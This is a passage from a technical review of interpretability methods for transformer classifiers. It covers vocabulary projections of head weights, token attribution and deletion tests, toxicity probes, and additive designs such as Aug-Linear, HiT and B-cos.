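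*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) deals separately with mixing and with states that never influence the output, in text generators such as GPT-2. Its Logit method applies the output weights only to what attention sends to the predicting position in each layer, but it credits everything sent from a position to that position's own token. ALTI-Logit also estimates how much of each state comes from each token and splits the credit accordingly. If a position adds 10 to the logit and another token accounts for half of its state, that token gets 5 of the 10.

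The two methods found the words that determine the grammar about equally well, and both did better than gradients and deletion. ALTI-Logit was better when the decisive word was far from the prediction, particularly for verbs that must agree with a distant subject. Arras and colleagues found that one of the datasets often marked the wrong subject, so part of this evidence is unreliable. For short sentences, following the path to the output may therefore matter more than undoing the mixing, and LogAt does neither.

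An attribution that follows the correct path can still be incomplete if it leaves out later layers. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured the effect of individual attention operations in a language model by replacing their outputs with an average. Multiplying an operation's output directly by the output weights gave scores that were uncorrelated with its true effect. Cutting every path through later attention layers also made a gradient-based estimate less accurate. The twenty operations it ranked highest accounted for 48% of the effect of the true top twenty, compared with 92% when those paths were intact. The paper tested network components rather than input tokens, but LogAt also multiplies vectors directly by the head's weights, without checking how they influence the output.

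## Ranking the whole vocabulary by the head's weights

Unlike the position reading, the vocabulary reading can be done without input text or running the model. Researchers have published the resulting word lists for a sentiment classifier's head, a toxicity detector and many parameters inside language models. The lists often look sensible, but most of the accompanying experiments don't test whether the listed words change a classifier's predictions.

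### Choosing the matrix and correcting for normalization

A language model has input embeddings and output embeddings. Its word-predicting head compares the output embeddings with the final state to score possible next words. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, while other models, including Llama 3.1, have two. The dot product of the classifier head's weights with the input embedding of "superb" estimates how the classifier head would respond to a state that still contained that vector. The dot product with the output embedding measures whether the classifier head gives higher scores to states from which the model would predict "superb" next. The state after "the acting was" may strongly predict "superb" even if the word never occurs in the text.

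The earlier corrections for class shifts and normalization can go into one formula. With w̄ for the average weight vector of all classes, g for the gains of the last normalization, and ē_v for the embedding of token v minus its own mean:

s_c(v) = (g ⊙ (w_c − w̄)) · ē_v

The symbol ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Sorting the tokens by s_c(v) gives the list for class c.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, leave out normalization when they project parameters and report that this works well. They chose GPT-2 because its word-predicting head is linear, whereas BERT's has a nonlinear layer before the output embeddings. They also considered replacing the dot products with the pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix, which makes it possible to reconstruct the original vector exactly from all its vocabulary scores. However, people read only the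 top of a list, and when Dar and colleagues kept just the 1,000 largest entries for random vectors, the dot products preserved the vectors' relations to one another far better than the pseudo-inverse did, with a similarity of 0.83 against 0.10.

### Why the head and the embeddings match only in part

A new classification head learns only from final states, but the residual connections link those states to the input embeddings. In GPT-2, which normalizes the input to each layer but not the running sum, the final state before the last normalization is the token's embedding e_i, plus its position vector p_i, plus an update u from each layer. Leaving the last normalization aside, the position score is

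w · h_i = w · e_i + w · p_i + Σ_l w · u_l,i

The first term on the right is the vocabulary score, the part of the position score that bypasses every layer. It would be a good guide to the position score if the layers' updates were small or unrelated to the head's direction.

Near the top of GPT-2 Medium, the updates are large enough to cancel the embedding almost completely. They contribute about −3.4 along the embedding's direction, based on the lengths and cosine that Balogh measured there.

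The case for output embeddings is stronger, because pretraining compares them with final states. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) tested whether this relation survives fine-tuning in DPR, a pair of BERT models trained to produce similar pooled vectors for a question and the passage that answers it. This training doesn't use BERT's word-predicting head, but when they applied the original head to the pooled vectors, 63% of the words shared by a question and its passage were among the top 20 tokens for the question, and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage. Before the training, the figures were 16% and 8%.

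Fine-tuning can strengthen the link between pooled vectors and words. However, unlike sorting reviews into two classes, matching questions to passages rewards a model for encoding the words they share. Conti and colleagues found no such link in the final states of a review classifier, although they compared the states directly with input embeddings. Ram and colleagues also projected states rather than a head's weights.

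### Word lists from a fine-tuned sentiment classifier

Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2, with a classification head, on IMDB film reviews. They subtracted the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones and projected the changes onto the vocabulary. For each kind of parameter and each layer, they sampled four vectors and judged by eye whether the top words expressed sentiment about films.

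All twelve samples from the vectors that a feed-forward network compares with the incoming state gave relevant words, such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Attention's query, key and value parameters, which also read the state, often did too. None of the 24 samples from the parameters that write a layer's output back into the state gave relevant words.

Dar and colleagues call this curious but do not explain it. The gradients may be the reason. During training, a weight vector that reads a state moves along that state, and GPT-2's states are related to words. A weight vector that writes to a state moves along the gradient from the head. In the last layer, that gradient starts out in a random direction, which need not resemble any word.

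The appendix also lists tokens for the classification head itself. The list for "negative" contains words such as "lame", "bland", "pointless" and "mediocre", as well as "CGI". The list for "positive" includes "cherish", "loves" and "friendships", but about half of its thirty entries are tokens that do not start a new word, such as "yssey" and "etooth". Dar and colleagues say these lists are for the head's "finetuning vector", which suggests that they projected the change in the weights rather than the final weights. If so, the two lists are probably opposite ends of one ranking, because training a two-class head moves its two weight vectors in opposite directions.

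A head also takes hidden states as input, so fine-tuning changes its weights by roughly a weighted sum of pooled states, with positive reviews adding to the weights for the positive class and negative reviews subtracting from them. If the classifier pools the last token, as GPT-2 classifiers usually do, the language model would use these same states to predict the next word. The list may then show which words GPT-2 would predict after favourable and unfavourable reviews. It could therefore look sensible even if deleting those words from a review hardly affected the classification. Dar and colleagues did not run a deletion test on the lists. The list may also describe only a small part of the head, if fine-tuning changes the direction of GPT-2's head as little as it changed RoBERTa's.

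### Carrying the classifier over to another model

Their quantitative test of the shared vocabulary space used the classifier without interpreting its head. They took states from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and had only been pretrained, and passed them to the three fine-tuned layers and head of the smaller GPT-2. The two models have states of different sizes, so Dar and colleagues translated each state h through the vocabulary:

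h′ = h E_A E_B⁺

E_A and E_B are the embedding matrices of the larger and smaller models, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The first multiplication turns the state into scores for the vocabulary, and the second turns those scores into a state for the smaller model. The translation involves no training.

Only three of 11 random seeds gave a combined classifier that did clearly better than chance on IMDB, with an accuracy of about 70% when the states came from the larger model's top layers. Translating through word scores can therefore preserve sentiment, but not reliably. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the vocabulary can express what the classifier needs. And because the translation uses scores for all 50,000 tokens, we can infer little from it about the 30 at the top of a list.

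In another test, Dar and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. When they projected the parameters onto the vocabulary, those of a layer in one model tended to match those of the same layer in the other. Without projection, the matches looked random. This result is consistent with the earlier argument about changes of basis.

### A toxicity probe and an intervention

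A probe is a small classifier trained on the states of a frozen model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to detect toxic comments from GPT-2 Medium's last-layer states, averaged over positions. They used 561,808 labelled comments, a tenth of them for validation, and the probe reached 94% accuracy. This is a favourable case for interpreting the probe's weights through the vocabulary, because the language model did not change. The tokens whose vectors had the highest dot products with those weights were nearly all obscene insults.

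Lee and colleagues then looked for the source of toxic text inside GPT-2. They searched the vectors that its feed-forward networks write into the state for those most similar to the probe, and found several whose top words were insults or sexual terms. They also combined 128 of these vectors by singular value decomposition, which extracts the main directions a set of vectors shares. Finally, they subtracted a multiple of one vector w from the last-layer state while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text:

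h′ = h − αw

An automated tool, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the output.

| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| Toxicity probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| One feed-forward vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Main shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |

Subtracting the probe vector nearly halved toxicity and made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A word list can look right for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour, so the intervention adds evidence that the direction affects what GPT-2 writes. However, the published comparison did not include a random vector of the same length as a control.

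The vocabulary ranking predicts much of this effect. If we ignore the final normalization, subtracting αw lowers the next-word logit of token v by α(w · e_v), which is α times its vocabulary score. With α = 1, the logit of an insult with a score of 5 falls by 5, and that of a neutral word with a score of 0.1 falls by 0.1. The experiment therefore supports reading the list as words that the direction promotes in GPT-2's output, but it does not show that the same words in a comment cause the probe to call it toxic. Testing that would require deleting the words from the comments and rerunning the probe.

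### Scoring every token by running the model

Another way to rank the vocabulary is to run the model on each token and compare the outputs. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten reward models, which are transformers trained to give a reply a single score for how much people would prefer it. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. This took about 128,000 runs for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Gemma 2.

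For a two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" ranked first with a score of 4.56, followed by "felicity" with 4.47. Slurs and words for violent crimes were near the bottom, with scores below −9, but so were "pathologist" and "blacks". Rankings differed greatly between models, even those from the same developer. Frequent words tended to score too high, and the models systematically undervalued references to some identity groups.

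These scores include everything the network does to a token, so they do not depend on whether the head and the embeddings share a space. However, they vary with the prompt. For example, the models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this. The score of "love" as a complete answer may also differ from its contribution to a longer reply.

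The same procedure takes little compute for an ordinary classifier, since it needs only one run per token, on a text containing just that token. Leemann and colleagues obtain a token's value in SLALOM this way. Comparing this ranking with the vocabulary reading would show whether the head's weights predict even the simplest behaviour of the whole network. But one-token texts are unlike the training data, so agreement would not show that the weights also predict the network's behaviour on full reviews.

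### Using a word-predicting head to assign scores to tokens

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, project a classifier's states onto the vocabulary and then test the resulting rankings by masking. They work with RoBERTa. At a chosen layer, they multiply each state by the gradient of the predicted class's logit and sum over the coordinates, which gives position i a score a_i. They then run RoBERTa's pretrained word-predicting head on that state. With P_i(t) for the probability it gives to token t, the score of an input token is

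score(t) = max(0, Σ_i P_i(t) a_i)

If the position of "cast" has a score of 2.0, and the word-predicting head gives 0.6 to "cast" and 0.3 to "superb" there, then "cast" receives 1.2 and "superb" receives 0.6. The method can therefore credit a word for information held at another position. But P_i(t) measures how well the state identifies a word, not the word's share of the score.

In one test, Hou and Castanon masked tokens in ranked order and recorded the classifier's accuracy. In the other, they started from a fully masked text and revealed the top-ranked tokens first. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve, for film reviews (SST-2) and news topics (AG News). Lower is better for masking and higher is better for revealing.

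| Ranking | SST-2, masking | SST-2, revealing | AG News, masking | AG News, revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Castanon, best layer | 0.609 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.661 | 0.897 |
| Shapley values | – | – | 0.567 | 0.905 |
| LIME | – | – | 0.792 | 0.851 |
| Random | 0.770 | 0.748 | 0.841 | 0.829 |

The large lead on SST-2 is hard to interpret because the integrated gradients results there come from a larger RoBERTa model. On AG News, the new method beat LIME but lost to Shapley values in both tests. Reporting the best layers also makes the method's results look better than they should. Those layers were 5 to 8 on SST-2 and 6, 8 and 9 on AG News, all well below the final states that the classification head uses.

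These rankings are for single texts. Hou and Castanon also built a word list for each class by adding up the scores over all texts assigned to it and giving more weight to words that are rare in Wikipedia. The top words in the lists of two classes overlapped much less than with competing methods. But low overlap isn't evidence that a vocabulary ranking is faithful. In a centred two-class head, the weight vectors are exact opposites, so the words at the top of one class's list are at the bottom of the other's, even if the head is untrained.

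### Several themes in one weight vector

A single sorted list may leave out some of the reasons for a prediction. A head's vector for "negative" might combine boredom, bad acting and poor special effects, and tokens for the strongest theme could fill the top of the list. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) addresses this problem for neurons, the hidden units of feed-forward networks. Its method, ROTATE, searches for directions that are close to a weight vector and strongly affect only a few tokens.

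It measures this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 of 100 tokens score 0, one scores +7 and one −7, the kurtosis is 50. For a weight vector w, ROTATE finds a rotated vector v that minimizes

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's vocabulary scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favors a few extreme scores, the second keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them. ROTATE then hides the tokens with extreme scores and repeats the search, 50 times per vector in the experiments. It also excludes poorly trained tokens whose embeddings have extreme lengths, because the search would otherwise favor them.

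To test the results, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each direction, then write some texts that fit the description and some that did not. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, between 46% and 71% of directions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top tokens of the original weight vector and hides them, did no better than chance on Gemma 2. This is a reason for caution about plain word lists, although the test covered neurons and not classification heads.

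Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single directions from the weights. The neuron's activation then fell towards zero on texts that matched the removed direction and stayed near its original value on other texts. Removing a direction from a neuron's output vector made that direction's top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in text decoded from the vector. Removing a different direction made them 14% to 24% more frequent.

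Kurtosis could also be a quick check on a classification head. A random vector usually gives a fairly even spread of vocabulary scores, so if training hasn't raised a head's kurtosis, the head probably has no clear word themes. A high kurtosis would mean that a few tokens stand out, but not that they influence predictions.

### Features in place of tokens

Some of what a classifier detects may not correspond to any word in its vocabulary. Sarcasm is an example. Sparse autoencoders offer a different set of units. According to a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, networks represent more features than they have neurons, and a sparse autoencoder separates them by converting each state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number a_j is the activation of one feature, and each feature has a direction f_j. For a strictly linear head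 and an autoencoder trained on its input, the logit is then

w · p ≈ Σ_j a_j (w · f_j) + constant

The dot product w · f_j is the feature's weight in the classifier. If a feature for sarcasm has a weight of −1.2 and an activation of 1.5 in some review, it lowers the "positive" logit by 1.8. This decomposition has the same form as a bag-of-words model, with features instead of words, and doesn't require final states to resemble embeddings.

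Avrahamy and colleagues tried the approach on neuron weights, selecting the autoencoder features whose detecting vectors had the highest dot products with a neuron's weights. Between 33% and 49% of these features passed the test with written texts, better than random but worse than ROTATE in every layer.

For a classifier, the sum is only as accurate as the autoencoder's reconstruction of the pooled state, and an autoencoder trained on the original language model may reconstruct a fine-tuned model's states poorly. Each feature's name is also an interpretation that needs to be tested. A feature's weight shows what the head responds to but doesn't identify the words that activated the feature, so ranking tokens would still require tracing each feature back through the layers.

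### The deletion test that is missing

A literature search found no deletion test of a vocabulary ranking taken from a fine-tuned classifier's head. The experiment would take little compute, but it needs a strictly linear head. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) uses one to answer multiple-choice questions. It scores each candidate answer by taking the dot product of the last token's final state and a single weight vector, with no constant or nonlinear function. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, that head has 1,024 weights. If it were trained on film reviews with a single output for "positive", there would be no class shift to correct.

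The experimenter would fine-tune the model from several random starting heads, saving each head before training, and compute three vocabulary rankings for each run, from the starting weights, the final weights and the difference between them. They would then measure the global deletion effect, defined earlier, for perhaps 500 words that each occur in at least 50 test reviews. Repeating the measurement with the words replaced by neutral substitutes instead of deleted would help separate the effect of losing the word from the effect of disturbing the text. The main result would be the rank correlation between the vocabulary scores and the measured effects. With 500 words, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.09.

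The ranking from the head's starting weights should score near zero. If the ranking from the final weights scores no better, it contains no usable information about which words matter. A planted code word would show whether the test can detect a known cause. The word weights of a bag-of-words model trained on the same reviews would be a harder comparison, because a list can correlate with the deletion effects just by containing words that are common in positive reviews. The head's ranking would be informative about this particular classifier only if it predicted the effects better than those weights, or improved their predictions when combined with them.

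Running the same test on a frozen language model with a trained head would separate two possible causes of failure. If the ranking worked there but not after full fine-tuning, the layers probably adapted to a nearly random head during fine-tuning. If it failed in both cases, the head's weights would be a poor guide even when they contain everything the classifier learned about the task.

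## Models built so that token contributions add up

Some researchers have changed the classifier so that token contributions add up to the class score by design. The three designs in this section are all somewhat less accurate than ordinary transformers.

### A fixed coefficient for each phrase

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, describe Aug-Linear, an additive classifier that gets its weights with the help of a language model. It cuts a text into overlapping words and short phrases and runs each phrase g through the language model separately. Averaging the resulting states over the phrase's tokens gives a vector φ(g), and a linear layer scores the sum of these vectors:

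logit = β + w · Σ_g φ(g) = β + Σ_g w · φ(g)

Attention in the language model mixes only tokens within the same phrase. A phrase g therefore has the same vector φ(g) and the same contribution w · φ(g) in every text. After training, software can store these contributions in a table and classify texts without the language model. This is the vocabulary reading applied to phrases, and it is exact because the model only sums the phrase vectors before applying the head.

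Using phrases lets the model capture some interactions between words. "Not bad" gets a positive coefficient, although "not" and "bad" are both negative. The shared vector w also gives coefficients for phrases that never occurred in training. A model trained only on shorter phrases produced coefficients for three-word phrases that had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's sentiment ratings, compared with 0.49 for a conventional model trained on three-word phrases. This agreement is evidence that the coefficients are plausible, but their faithfulness follows from the formula.

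The table compares Aug-Linear's accuracy with that of a fine-tuned BERT and of a conventional linear model with a separate weight for each phrase.

| Dataset | Conventional linear model | Aug-Linear | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news sentiment | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
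| Average | 83.0% | 87.7% | 92.9% |

Aug-Linear closes about half of the gap, but only with a language model already fine-tuned on the same task. In an earlier version of the paper, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022), Singh and colleagues also tried phrase vectors from a BERT without fine-tuning, and accuracy averaged 78.0%, below that of the conventional linear model. They also had Aug-Linear classify the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT classify the rest. Accuracy was only about half a point lower than with BERT alone, but just half of the predictions had exact explanations.

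Even when phrase coefficients are fixed, a word's effect depends on the words around it. Suppose the coefficients are −0.5 for "not", −1.5 for "bad" and +3.0 for "not bad". Without the constant term, the text "not bad" scores 1.0. Deleting "not" also removes the pair, so the score falls by 2.5, to −1.5, even though the coefficient of "not" is negative. To predict how far the score will fall when a word is deleted, a reader has to add the coefficients of the word and all the phrases that contain it, then subtract those of any new phrases that form when its neighbours come together.

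The model sums over short phrases, so it cannot represent interactions between distant words. When Singh and colleagues used similar models to predict brain activity from stories, two small brain regions seemed to respond strongly only if "says" occurred together with "me" or "you". The model cannot capture this condition when the words are far apart.

### Image patches that never exchange information

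A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, restrict this design so that the class score is a sum over patches. They call the result the Hindered Transformer, or HiT.

In HiT, only the classification token attends to the patches, and only the patches pass through the feed-forward networks. With c for the state of the classification token and x_i for the state of patch i, layer l computes

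c ← c + attention from c to the patches

x_i ← x_i + FFN(x_i)

The state x_i never receives information from another patch. The state c only accumulates sums, because no nonlinear function processes it between layers. If u_i,l is the vector that attention brings from patch i in layer l, the final state is

c_final = c_start + Σ_l Σ_i u_i,l + constants

Applying the linear head to each term gives every patch a contribution of w · Σ_l u_i,l. Jeanneret and colleagues divide the constants and the starting state evenly among the patches, so the contributions add up to the logit. Their formulas omit layer normalization. A normalization just before the head would scale every contribution by the same number, which depends on the whole image.

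Keeping the patches separate lowers accuracy considerably. The comparison here is with DeiT3, a standard vision transformer whose training code HiT adapts.

| Dataset | DeiT3 | HiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general objects) | 83.6% | 75.0% |
| CUB-2011 (birds) | 84.9% | 79.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 92.8% | 86.2% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 95.0% | 88.6% |

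These results already include a compromise. Without any exchange between patches, HiT reached only 71.5% on ImageNet. Jeanneret and colleagues gained 3.5 points by averaging the states of two-by-two blocks of neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. The explanation divides each block's contribution equally among its four patches. The total is still exact, but the equal division is a convention, because later feed-forward networks process the average nonlinearly. In a smaller model, replacing the averaging with a trained convolution, which mixes neighbouring patches more freely, raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% but made it impossible to separate the patches' contributions.

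To test faithfulness, Jeanneret and colleagues restored regions to a blank image in ranked order, then removed regions from the full image. They measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion. On ImageNet, HiT's own contributions scored 0.57 for insertion and 0.12 for deletion. On the same model, Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images, scored 0.49 and 0.15, and a version of attention rollout scored 0.40 and 0.21. They also ran a second version of the test with blurred regions. Across both versions and all six datasets, HiT's contributions were best or tied for best in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was insertion on the bird images, where rollout scored 0.47 and HiT's contributions scored 0.36. They did not compare HiT with a vector decomposition or a method that removes one patch at a time.

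A text classifier built this way would resemble SLALOM, except that in later layers the attention weights would also depend on the information already gathered at the classification token. "Not" could still override "good" by receiving more attention, but the state at "good" would never contain the information that "not" came before it.

### A whole transformer as one input-dependent linear map

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, let tokens mix freely but change the arithmetic so that each token's share remains calculable. An ordinary layer computes each output as w · x + b. A B-cos layer drops the constant b, scales w to length 1 (written ŵ) and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input:

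output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Take ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. With B = 1 the output is 3, as in an ordinary layer without a constant. With B = 2 it is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is also the dot product of x with the weight vector (0.6, 0). In general, the layer applies the input-dependent weights

w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ

Raising B shrinks the output unless x points in the same direction as ŵ or directly opposite. Training therefore pushes the weights to align with input patterns useful for the task.

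The rest of the transformer fits the same form. Attention multiplies vectors by the weights α_ij, an activation function multiplies each number by the ratio of its output to its input, and a residual connection adds the identity matrix. For one text, with its embeddings in X, the network is a product of matrices:

logits = W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · X = W(X) X

Token i contributes the dot product of its embedding with its own part of W(X). These contributions, including those of the special tokens, add up to the logit. Unlike DecompX, the method has no constants to divide among the tokens.

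To convert a pretrained model, Wang and colleagues remove all constants, as well as the tanh in BERT's pooler, and replace the linear layers with B-cos layers that start from the same weights. They then fine-tune the model on the task, with B set to 1.25 or 1.5. They train each class's probability separately, using binary cross-entropy instead of a softmax. As a side effect, each logit alone determines its class's probability, so adding the same vector to every class's weights would change the probabilities, unlike with a softmax.

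Converting an ordinary BERT lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 78.6% on HateXplain, from 94.1% to 91.0% on IMDB, and by about one point on AG News. Training the converted model on unlabelled text for 20 epochs before fine-tuning raised its IMDB accuracy to 92.9%, but increased the total number of training steps from 4,330 to about 37,000.

The conversion can also make a classifier rely more on misleading words. In HateXplain, 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" are labeled toxic. An ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, compared with 57% for a B-cos model with B = 1.5 and 74% for one with B = 2.5.

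### How much of the gain comes from the explanation

Wang and colleagues compared the B-cos contributions with attribution methods applied to an ordinary BERT. Besides comprehensiveness, they used a pointing test, which joins texts from different classes and measures how much of the positive credit for each class falls on the text from that class. This test removes no words, and random attributions would score about 50. Both measures are in points out of 100, and higher is better.

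| Method | AG News, compr. | IMDB, compr. | HateXplain, compr. | AG News, pointing | IMDB, pointing | HateXplain, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| B-cos | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |

B-cos beats the best other method by an average of 14.3 points on comprehensiveness. It also has the best sufficiency on all three datasets, with slightly negative values. Its lead in the pointing test is smaller, and sampled Shapley values do slightly better than B-cos on IMDB.

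Part of the lead in comprehensiveness may come from the model rather than the explanation, because the B-cos scores were measured on a different classifier. Wang and colleagues also ran the other methods on the converted DistilBERT, which helps separate the two effects. B-cos led the best other method by an average of 10.1 points when that method ran on the ordinary DistilBERT, and by 7.3 when it ran on the converted one. On the converted model, the lead was 12.5 points on HateXplain but only 3.7 on AG News. DecompX was not tested on DistilBERT, so the strongest competitor may be missing.

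The B-cos ablations on HateXplain changed one component at a time. Setting B to 1, which removes the pressure towards alignment, lowered comprehensiveness only from 59.7 to 57.2. Restoring the usual softmax loss lowered it to 49.2. Applying the same arithmetic to an ordinary BERT, ignoring the constants, gave 44.9, the same score as DecompX. The training loss therefore mattered more for comprehensiveness than alignment did. Alignment had a larger effect on the pointing test, where removing it lowered the score by 7.4 points.

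### What each design gives up

| Design | What determines a contribution | Do the contributions add up to the logit? | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-Linear | The phrase alone | Yes, with one constant | 4.1 to 5.9 points |
| HiT | The patch, and the attention it gets in this image | Yes, after dividing constants and pooled blocks evenly | 5.5 to 8.6 points |
| B-cos | The token and the whole text | Yes, with no constant | About 1 to 3 points |

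The accuracy losses are only roughly comparable because they come from different tasks and baselines, but the design that mixes tokens most freely loses the least. Only Aug-Linear has one list of weights for all texts, as a bag-of-words model does. A B-cos model's weights change with each text, so it offers an exact counterpart to the position reading but not to the vocabulary reading.

### Why an exact sum is not a full explanation

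Any model's logit can be divided into token contributions that add up exactly, even if those contributions explain nothing. For example, each token could get a share of the logit in proportion to the squared length of its embedding. In the review "dull plot, superb cast", the squared lengths are 0.34, 0.17, 0.50 and 0.20, and the logit without its constant is 0.7. "Dull" then gets +0.20, although its true contribution in that bag-of-words model is −1.4.

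B-cos contributions are better founded because they follow the network's own calculations. However, *B-cos GNNs* (2026), a paper on networks for graph data, points out that ordinary networks with ReLU, a simple activation function, can also be rewritten exactly with input-dependent weights. Exactness alone therefore does not distinguish B-cos models from ordinary ones, which generally lack the alignment between weights and inputs.

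Contributions computed from input-dependent weights also leave out how one token changes the weight of another. In the B-cos layer with ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, suppose the input (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from "good" and (0, 4) from "not". The weights are (0.6, 0), so "good" contributes 1.8 and "not" contributes nothing. Deleting "not" still raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because its only effect was to lower the cosine, and with it the weight on "good", from 1 to 0.6.

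Gradient times input does include this effect, at least for small changes, and in this example its scores also add up to the output.

| | good | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |
| Effect of the word's presence | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.60 |

As with the two rules for the tanh unit, both sums are exact, but neither gives both words contributions that match the effect of deleting them. Using the gradient does not always help. When Wang and colleagues used it in place of the B-cos weights on their HateXplain model, comprehensiveness fell from 59.7 to 44.9.

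Real B-cos models show the same difficulty with negation. Wang and colleagues report that the total score for a phrase such as "not good" tends to match its meaning, but that "good" gets a positive score in some texts and a negative one in others. The calculation shows which weight the model applied to "good", but to learn why that weight was negative, a user has to trace the attention weights and cosines that produced it, or change the surrounding words and rerun the model.

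HiT leaves a similar gap, because removing one patch changes the attention that all the others receive. Jeanneret and colleagues also note that their maps show where in the image the evidence was, but not which features the model used. In Aug-Linear, no phrase can change another's coefficient, so the coefficients predict exactly what happens when phrases are added or removed. They don't explain how BERT combines words within a phrase, such as "not" and "bad", through twelve layers of attention into a single positive number.
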